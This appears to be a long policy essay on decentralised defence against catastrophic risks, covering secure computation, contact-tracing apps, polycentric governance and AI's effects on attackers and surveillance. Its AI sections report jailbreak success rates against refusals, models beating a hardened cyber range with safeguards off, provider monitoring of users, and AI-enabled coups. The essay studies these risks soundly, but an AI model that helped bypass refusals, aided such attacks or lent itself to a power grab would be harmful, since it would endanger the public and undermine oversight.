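Whoever runs a society's defences gains power over the people being protected. If one authority does all the watching, defending and deciding, everyone's safety and freedom depend on how well it behaves. Some writers therefore want to spread these powers out. One power can be spread out while another stays centralised. For instance, households and companies might handle much of their own defence while a single agency writes the safety rules.

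### Releasing only what the watcher needs

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use *structured transparency* to mean the aim of allowing desired uses of information while preventing misuse. A system achieves this to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is the secret ballot, which reveals the totals but not who voted for whom.

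They trace most privacy problems to three difficulties. The owner of a record can't control what someone else does with a copy of it. Useful facts also come bundled with irrelevant ones, so a bar that only needs to know whether a customer is old enough sees everything on the driving licence. And an overseer who checks for abuse normally has to see the data, and so becomes one more person who could abuse it.

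Cryptography can now reduce the last two difficulties considerably. Suppose three hospitals want to know the total number of cases of a rare poisoning they have treated, but none wants to show the others its own figure. Hospital A, which has seven cases, picks three random numbers that add up to 7, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. B and C do the same with their figures.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
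|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cases | 52 | −31 | −14 | 7 |
| B's cases | 18 | 40 | −56 | 2 |
| C's cases | −9 | −23 | 32 | 0 |
| Each hospital announces its total | 61 | −14 | −38 | 9 |

The announced totals add up to nine cases, and no hospital has seen another's figure. This is a very simple form of *secure multi-party computation*. In theory such methods can do any calculation on hidden data, though complicated ones need much more computing or communication. They also depend on the parties staying independent. If hospitals A and B conspire, they can subtract their own figures from the total and learn C's.

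Garfinkel mentions two further uses in his talk. Researchers designed a way to detect tax fraud by comparing one company's reported purchases with another's reported sales, without collecting either company's accounts. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll showed that an agency can often prove to the public that it is following an approved rule without revealing the rule's details.

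Several people can also share control over who may search the data, much as some safe-deposit boxes open only with several keys. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive search and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate one.

| Who must approve a search | Abusive search goes ahead | Genuine search is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder acting alone | 10% | 10% |
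| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule makes both mistakes much rarer. But if the same government appoints all five keyholders, or can threaten them, they may behave like one person, in which case the first row applies.

These methods have two limits as a way to catch attackers. They protect the people a search clears, but they don't reduce false alarms, so the detector discussed earlier would still flag 8 million innocent people. They also work equally well for bad purposes. A dictatorship could search everyone's messages for dissent and learn only the dissidents' names. Trask and colleagues accept this and say one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

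Nielsen has a more ambitious aim, which he calls *provably beneficial surveillance*. It would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people liberties at least as good as those they have now. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, some mathematical and others practical safeguards. Most past systems were badly designed for this purpose. They had little outside oversight and no competition, and they rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it suggests there are probably many easy improvements that nobody has tried.

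Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm technology companies seem to have done with what they know. Apple knows far more about him, he says, than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. One plausible explanation is that Apple has to worry about courts, rivals and customers who can leave. A worldwide panopticon would not have rivals, and nobody could leave it. Nielsen thinks surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computing, which makes it harder to spread out, and he does not offer a design for doing so.

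### Watching the watchers

The physicist and novelist David Brin proposed a different solution, *reciprocal transparency*, in *The Transparent Society* (1998). It lets the authorities see citizens but gives citizens an equal ability to see the authorities and one another.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks proposals for mutual transparency ignore differences in power. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), he imagines a police officer who demands to see someone's identification. With the name, the officer can search databases, open a police record or add the person to a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Information is more useful to people who are already powerful, so an equal exchange can widen the gap in power.

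Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that secrecy helps the powerful even more. He compares society to a restaurant. In an open room, other diners notice and disapprove of anyone who leans over to eavesdrop. If paper screens separated the tables, anyone could eavesdrop unseen. He adds that free societies have long controlled elites by setting them against each other, and that citizens can pool their influence in campaigning organisations.

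Schneier and Brin agree that people should be able to watch officials. Schneier gives the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place, and prosecutors charged him with perjury once the recording came out. They also offered Crespo a shorter sentence. Schneier and Brin disagree about whether ordinary people should be equally exposed. Schneier thinks openness should apply mainly to those in power, while Brin doubts that anyone can be trusted to decide who counts as powerful.

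Crespo's recording helped him because a court was willing to hear it. In Iran, the authorities jailed a student for filming protests. Reciprocal transparency therefore seems to work best where power is already fairly well divided, and it can't create that division by itself.

It is also a weak defence against mass murder. Diners can see each other because they share a room, but neighbours can't see somebody building a weapon at home. For them to notice, the openness would have to extend into everyone's home. People would then have to let everybody they know watch them there, and evidence from East Germany suggests that this does lasting damage to trust.

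### Tracing infections without a list of contacts

The largest test of decentralised watching came during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health officials wanted to warn people who had been near an infected person, including strangers on a bus. The obvious method was to collect everyone's contacts in a central database. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, designed an alternative, now usually called *exposure notification*, that did without one:

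1. Each phone uses Bluetooth to broadcast a random-looking code. In the version built by Apple and Google, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification v1.2*, the code changes about every 15 minutes, so that nobody can follow a phone around.
2. Each phone also stores the codes it receives from phones nearby.
3. Someone who tests positive can choose to upload information that identifies the codes their own phone sent.
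4. Other phones regularly download this information and look for matches among the codes they have stored. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

The central server therefore received the anonymous codes of infected people, but not their names or any record of where they had been or whom they had met. The health authority didn't know who had received a warning unless that person got in touch. A court could not order the server's operators to hand over a map of people's contacts, because they never had one. Troncoso and colleagues also designed the system to delete data after 14 days and to stop working once people stopped using the app.

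Singapore shows why this mattered. Its authorities announced that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, as *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) notes.

The decentralised design had weaknesses too. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that it exposed too much about infected users to the public. If a phone shows when the risky contact took place, and its owner met only one person that day, the owner knows who was infected. The design also left power with Apple and Google, which controlled the software on almost all smartphones. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected users to share the venues they had visited. This protected privacy, but it also meant two companies had overruled an elected government's health service.

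The app appears to have worked. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied its first three months in England and Wales, when about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million warnings, and 6% of the people warned went on to report a positive test. That is a far higher share than any search for terrorists could achieve, and a false alarm led to some days at home rather than a police investigation.

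Wymant and colleagues estimated the infections averted in two ways:

| Method | Cases averted | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Model based on warnings, positive tests and how well people quarantined | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 |
| Comparison of similar neighbouring areas with different numbers of users | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |

About 1.9 million cases were recorded in that period, so the app prevented perhaps 13% to 24% of the cases there would otherwise have been. Use of the app was not random, and people in areas with many users may have been more careful in other ways, which would make the higher figure too high. But a change of settings in late October 2020 provided an accidental experiment. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, point out that the change nearly tripled the number of warnings per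 case, and that the estimated effect rose by a similar factor. They estimate that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

Other places benefited less. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app averted at most 10,894 infections from March to July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. The privacy protections also made evaluation harder. In *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, Kendall (2021) says her co-authors had very little data to work with. A society that can't measure how well a safety system works may have more trouble improving it or knowing when to switch it off.

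### Willing participants and hidden attackers

Exposure notification relied on people who wanted it to work. Most infected people don't want to harm their friends, and most people want to know if they have been exposed. Troncoso and colleagues chose not to try to catch users who broke the rules, because they judged that finding a few irresponsible people did not justify reducing everyone else's privacy. Bostrom's argument requires the opposite judgement, because the attackers he describes won't cooperate and could defeat a voluntary app by leaving their phones at home.

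Disease control can also work despite large gaps in coverage. The app worked only if both people had it, and if users had mixed at random with everyone else, it would have covered only about 8% of contacts (28% of 28%). But each infection prevented also prevents those that would have followed, so a patchy system can still slow an epidemic considerably, whereas intercepting 8% of nuclear bombers has no such multiplying effect.

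Structured transparency can help to find hidden attackers when someone other than the attacker holds the relevant data. For example, an attacker might split a dangerous DNA order between two companies so that neither order looks suspicious. The companies could run a joint search that reveals customers whose combined orders are dangerous and keeps the rest of their customer lists secret. This is a chokepoint control that protects privacy, and like other chokepoint controls, it fails when the attacker doesn't need to buy anything unusual.

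### Defence without a commander

If nobody can find all the attackers, another option is to make their attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a political programme around this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect, and choose those that don't require handing more power to a central authority.

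In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that these two aims belong together because free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. He contrasts his programme with Bostrom's freedom tags and objects that the centre is often itself a source of risk. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

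Clean indoor air is probably the best example of the kind of defence he wants. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would normally infect three others. If ventilation and filters halve that number, and masks and staying at home when ill halve it again, each person infects only 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. The filters work without anyone having to know who is ill, who released the virus or whether it was released deliberately. They would also reduce colds and flu, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if no attack came.

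Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that would have been several times worse than COVID-19. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, pocket air testers can detect the new virus within a day or so of its discovery, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow simple advice, which is enough because filters already protect most buildings. This is only a story, but it illustrates how a defence can succeed even when a large minority ignores it. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026) discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

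### When more investment favours the defender

Ben Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that faster technological progress need not help attackers and defenders equally. In several kinds of conflict, they suggest, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a few soldiers can't guard a long border, so a small invading force will find a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover it, there are no gaps left.

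They apply the same reasoning to software. A simplified version supposes that a program contains V flaws, that the attacker finds each one with probability a, and that the defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability d. Then

flaws the attacker can use ≈ V × a × (1 − d)

The table assumes 100 flaws and lets both sides improve at the same rate.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
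|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

As tools for finding flaws improve, the defender becomes less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and then becomes safer. This supports Buterin's hope that a society can get through a dangerous period by continuing to develop technology. However, an attacker usually needs only one flaw, so the defender is not really safe until it finds nearly all of them, at the far end of the table.

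The result also depends on whether defenders can fix the weaknesses they find. Engineers can fix software centrally, although many owners are slow to install updates and new versions bring new flaws. Human bodies are much harder to fix. If researchers discovered every weakness in the immune system, attackers could use that knowledge immediately, while defenders would have to develop vaccines and get them to billions of people. More investment may therefore favour defenders in computing long before it favours them in biology, if it ever does.

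### One undefended route

An attacker can choose the weapon, so a society needs good defences against all of them. If there are five ways to destroy a civilisation, and each independently has a 90% chance of being met with a good defence, the chance that all five are is only 59%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives biological weapons as an example of a technology that looks much easier to use than to defend against.

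Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds the possibility of "dominant recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies exist. His most extreme example is a recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously. He thinks the only protection against such a recipe may be to avoid the research that leads to it.

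This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but a much weaker one to investing in defence. Containing 80% of attacks cuts the risk from them to a fifth, and a society can combine defence with other measures. People can also test a filter or a firewall openly without spying on anyone, which is an advantage over interception.

Paying for it is a more immediate problem. Nielsen points out in his earlier notes that markets undersupply safety, and that both Buterin and Bostrom leave this unsolved. Suppose an air filter costs an office $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $400 in sick days and saves people elsewhere in the city $2,000, because the staff infect fewer of them. The total savings exceed the cost, but the owner would lose $600 a year. If every owner reasons this way, a city can remain badly protected even though everyone would gain from protection.

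A subsidy of $600 would solve the problem in this example, and so would a building code that requires filters. Nielsen mentions taxes on technologies that harm others, and new financial instruments to reward safety. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, since there may be no survivors to sue the owners and few owners could pay the damages.

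All of these remedies except the financial instruments need a legislature or a court, so decentralised defence still depends on some central power. But a law about air filters restricts people's autonomy only slightly, because inspectors can check the ventilation without monitoring what people in the building say. Nielsen's subtler worry is that solving the problems of technology with more technology shifts power towards the people who design it. Home users who can't understand or replace a security system may control it only in name.

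### Many centres of decision

*Polycentric governance* means government by many overlapping centres of decision, none of which commands all the others. Its best-known advocate was the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that made their own rules for sharing a fishery or a pasture and so avoided ruining it. Many scholars had assumed that only a state takeover or private ownership could prevent such ruin.

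In Alanya, Turkey, fishers had fought over the best places to fish. After about ten years of experiments, they agreed to draw lots each September for starting places. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They needed hardly any police, because a fisher who arrived at a good spot and found an intruder there had every reason to complain, and the others would support the complaint since they might be the next victims.

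Ostrom had also studied American police forces. She and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally did patrol work at least as well as large ones, but services such as crime laboratories worked better when they covered a larger area. Different tasks suit different scales, and overlapping authorities let people compare results and copy what works.

Alanya had several advantages that a world threatened by weapons of mass destruction would lack. The fishers knew one another, cheating was easy to see, and the person it harmed was the one best placed to notice it. Most importantly, one cheat could not destroy the fishery, so the community could begin with mild penalties and learn from its mistakes.

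In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance of power between the state and society. Where the state is too weak, people live in fear of feuds and local strongmen, or under strict customs that leave them little freedom. Where it is too strong for society to control, they live under despotism. Liberty survives in a narrow corridor between the two, where the state and society are both strong and each keeps growing to match the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

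On this view, a more capable police force need not reduce freedom if courts, journalists and voters become more capable too. This corrects premise 4, which treats close control as the end of autonomy. It also suggests judging any new surveillance power by whether the public gained an equally effective new way to stop its abuse. But nothing guarantees that a society can always restrain a state strong enough to protect it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home, a state strong enough to prevent it might be too strong for any society to restrain.

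### The least careful state

So far these arrangements all operate within a country. Between countries, decentralisation faces the *weakest-link problem*, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Suppose that all 195 states have to maintain some safeguard, and that each complies with 99% probability. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them comply is

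0.99^195 ≈ 14%

For a 90% chance that every state complies, each would have to be about 99.95% reliable. Reducing the number of states that have to comply helps much more. If only ten states could produce the dangerous material, 99% reliability in each would give a 90% chance that all ten comply.

Governments copy their neighbours and respond to the same pressures, so their choices are not independent. This raises the chance of full compliance above 14%, but it also raises the chance that many states fail together.

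On average, about two of the 195 states would fail. How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers can move. If they are spread evenly among states and stay at home, 1% of them live in the states that failed, so the worldwide interception rate can't exceed 99%, however good the other 193 police forces are. If they can travel, or order what they need from abroad, many more of them will use the two states that failed.

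Sovereign states have nevertheless solved one weakest-link problem, smallpox. The disease killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, and while it circulated in one country, it could return to any other. In 1966 the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, approved the money for an intensified eradication campaign by two votes. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

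The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that this was possible without a world government mainly because the countries' interests matched. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one also gained by doing so, because it would save its own people and they couldn't be reinfected from abroad. It needed money and expertise more than threats. Rich countries had good reason to provide that help, because they could stop vaccinating their own people once the disease was gone everywhere. By common estimates, the United States spent more on smallpox vaccination in a single year than all foreign donors gave to the whole campaign.

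The biology was also unusually favourable. Smallpox infected only humans, so it could not persist in animals. Its obvious rash made cases easy to find. The vaccine was cheap, survived hot weather and worked after one dose. Teams could therefore look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case instead of everyone.

Even so, the historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams vaccinated people by force in the final stages of the smallpox campaign in South Asia. The last few people who refuse can face such pressure because everyone's safety depends on them.

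Deliberate attacks lack most of these advantages. A government that hides a weapons laboratory believes that it gains from having one, and the laboratory is harder to spot than a smallpox case, which shows as a rash. The Soviet Union cooperated on smallpox eradication, where its interests matched everyone else's and success was easy to check, but cheated on biological weapons, where neither was true. It proposed eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, but its secret weapons programme also produced the virus.

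### Where a common rule is still needed

Decentralised arrangements work well when they help even if only some people take part, when people benefit from taking part, and when society can survive some failures. Some threats meet these conditions much better than others.

| Threat | What happens if some people or states don't take part | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, natural or deliberate | Protection falls, but the measures still slow the disease | Clean air, vaccines and voluntary warnings, with public money |
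| Attacks on computers | Careless owners suffer most, though attackers can use their machines against others | Secure software, with liability or minimum standards |
| Pathogens made from ordered DNA | Attackers go to the supplier that doesn't check | The same screening rule wherever suppliers operate |
| Weapons made from household materials | One missed attacker can destroy a city | Near-perfect interception everywhere, if anything works at all |

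The third row needs a common rule, but countries can agree on one without a single authority over them all. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is another of Barrett's examples. Countries that joined agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that did not. This made staying outside expensive, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Hopkins's idea of spreading DNA screening through conditions on market access relies on the same kind of pressure.

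The ozone agreement also shows that outsiders can sometimes do the watching. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The stations could do this by measuring the air, without watching anyone, because the banned activity left a trace that spread across borders, but a small laboratory might leave no such trace.

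Where states need a central power, they can still divide control over it. Buterin's last resort for dangerous AI, for example, would let industrial AI chips run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave a rival's running. Any one of the three could cause a worldwide stop by refusing to sign, which makes abuse by a single faction difficult but mistaken stops fairly likely. If each body had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing during a crisis, the chance of a mistaken stop would be about 27%.

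A narrow rule of this kind works only if the dangerous technology requires something scarce that can be controlled, such as advanced chips, or leaves a trace that others can detect. Easy nukes would do neither. Dividing control of a panopticon among many parties might make it less likely to become a tyranny, but people would still have to wear the surveillance tags.

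## AI as a test: one technology that strengthens both the individual and the watcher

Artificial intelligence now supplies some of the expert help that a lone attacker usually needs, and some of the software that Bostrom's surveillance tags need to interpret what people are doing. It could strengthen the first premise of the pessimistic argument by giving more people dangerous skills, and it makes the close control in the third premise much cheaper.

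### What AI adds to a lone attacker

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

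AI made no significant difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. AI's plausible effect on the completion rate ranges from a cut of three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though it might also have lowered that chance. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The models often made mistakes where a task depended on exact genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

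Righetti, a senior member of the team, had earlier described a scenario in which AI coaching multiplies by eleven the number of people able to start an epidemic. The models of mid-2025 seem to have fallen well short of that, although a trial with novices can't measure how much AI helps people who already have some of the skills.

The trial's age is a bigger problem, because results about AI can go out of date within months. The clearest example comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, and in April 2026 a model completed its small, weakly defended one for the first time. The institute then built a hardened network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models beat it by December, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew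 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Real targets would be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, had found no success against fully hardened targets.

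Criminals are using weaker tools than these. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 3 November, British experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have stopped nearly all those the agency saw. The attacks are also easy to detect for now because they are noisy.

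An NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. But defenders have the same tools, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. This roughly fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which better tools for finding flaws help attackers first and defenders later.

AI has clearly given individuals more power to attack computers, but the evidence that it has given them more destructive power in biology is much weaker. The difference makes sense, because software can carry out a computer attack from start to finish, whereas making a virus takes someone with practical skill and a laboratory. None of these results comes close to a Type-1 vulnerability, but they suggest that the number of people able to cause serious harm can jump within a year, which leaves little time to update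 laws and defences.

### What AI adds to the watcher

Secret police have usually been able to record far more than they could read. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, which take over an hour to read, so one full-time officer can keep up with about seven people. Reading what everyone in the world says would take more than a billion officers.

Suppose instead that it costs ten cents for an AI model to read a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person's speech comes to about eight million tokens a year, which would cost roughly 80 cents to read. For eight billion people, that would be about $6 billion, well under 1% of the $1.1 trillion that Bostrom allowed for his panopticon. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, as would the staff who respond to alerts.

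Even if AI can tell a novelist from a plotter better than a keyword search can, using it to read messages at low cost does not solve the base-rate problem. The problem matters less for repression, because a ruler can tolerate far more mistakes than an officer looking for one bomber can. *AI-tocracy* found that AI already helps with repression.

### A chokepoint with 800 million people in it

AI companies already use AI to watch their own customers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works on ChatGPT:

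1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff look at flagged conversations in context.
3. The company closes the accounts of users who have seriously broken its rules. They can appeal.
4. Investigators examine the most worrying cases further, and tell the police if they see an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. The user need not have named a target, a method or a time.

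OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a soldier used ChatGPT to plan an explosion in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, says it set up an internal channel for alerts about its 800 million weekly users. In June 2025 the system flagged a Canadian user who had written about gun violence. The company considered telling the police, decided there was no imminent and credible plan, and closed the account. Early in 2026 the same user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

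British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also wants to change criminal law so that somebody is accountable for AI.

OpenAI has since said that it made over 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026, or about one for every four million of its 800 million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI's claim that the referrals help to disrupt violent plots may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early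 2027.

The documented cases of OpenAI reporting users to the authorities vary a great deal. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that OpenAI alerted the authorities and a court gave him eight years' probation. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that OpenAI passed the records of a user in Brazil to the FBI, which contacted the country's justice ministry. State police then arrested the man on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

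In Strasbourg, a man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. According to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*, the FBI alerted the French police, who raided his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, but he was sent to a psychiatric hospital against his will.

The Florida case suggests that monitoring can protect people, but it works best on users who confide their plans to a company, which a careful attacker won't do. None of the three cases involved mass destruction.

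Tumbler Ridge shows the harm a high threshold for calling the police can do, and Strasbourg suggests how a low one would affect people who never act. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told the *Times* that the police should decide which threats are credible, and that the law should make AI companies report suspicious activity as banks do. He added that OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflects badly on its product. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objected that a legal duty to report could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, expects that a flood of reports would mostly overwhelm the police.

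Screening DNA orders at a chokepoint leaves most people alone, but that advantage largely disappears when the chokepoint is a chatbot used by 800 million people. Many of them tell it things about their health, marriages or politics that they would not put in an email. They have at least as much reason to censor themselves as Wikipedia's readers had after the Snowden disclosures.

The government can also use the same records. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that American investigators of child abuse asked OpenAI to identify a suspect from the user's prompts. Few people would object to that investigation, but a government looking for dissidents could make the same request.

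### Vetting customers and tracking chips

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. So refusals need monitoring to back them up. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and checks more of their conversations together.

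Another approach is to give the least restricted models only to approved customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Ordinary users do not have to be vetted, but this approach favours established institutions over independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy.

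Governments could track computing power instead of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is practical because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. A 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations. At about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, a typical figure for an advanced chip at the time, such a run would keep about 8,000 chips busy for a year, so a rule like this reveals almost nothing about ordinary users.

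*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, reports that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 8,000 chips today would need about 900 after two years, 100 after four, and one after eight. A government that wanted to keep control of models of that quality would have to keep lowering its tracking threshold until it was tracking people's home computers. Tracking chips delays this problem, but it could eventually turn into the surveillance it was supposed to avoid.

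### Where open weights escape

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer can't withdraw the model, cut off users' access or see what they ask, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. It also blames illegal resellers of access to AI services, who presumably make it hard for a provider to identify the real customer.

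| Control | What it reveals about users | How open weights escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Who they are, where they work and what they want the model for | Rejected applicants can download an open model once a comparable one exists |
| Monitoring by the provider | Everything they type, and patterns over months | The conversation never reaches the provider |
| Tracking of large computing clusters | Almost nothing, unless they rent a great deal of computing power | Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it |
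| Limits on publishing weights | Nothing directly | Existing copies stay in circulation, and developers in other countries may publish more |

Open weights therefore limit how long vetting and monitoring can work. If open models match today's best closed ones in a year, these two controls delay a determined attacker by about a year. They may still catch careless attackers after that.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that publishing the weights of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. A government could forbid publication above some level of capability, which would restrict fairly few developers. But if somebody published such a model anyway, the government would have to search private computers to remove it. So such a ban is compatible with a good deal of autonomy only if it prevents publication, and probably only if most countries with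 capable developers adopt it.

### When a few people control AI

Keeping strong AI in a few hands creates the opposite danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describe it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). So far, anyone seizing power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and they can refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, although many had expected them to shoot. If AI systems could do most of the work of such people, a leader would need far fewer of them to cooperate.

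A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plot fails if any participant exposes it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 1,000 people would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, but one that needs ten would succeed about 90% of the time. Real coups can survive a few defectors, so the real difference is probably smaller.

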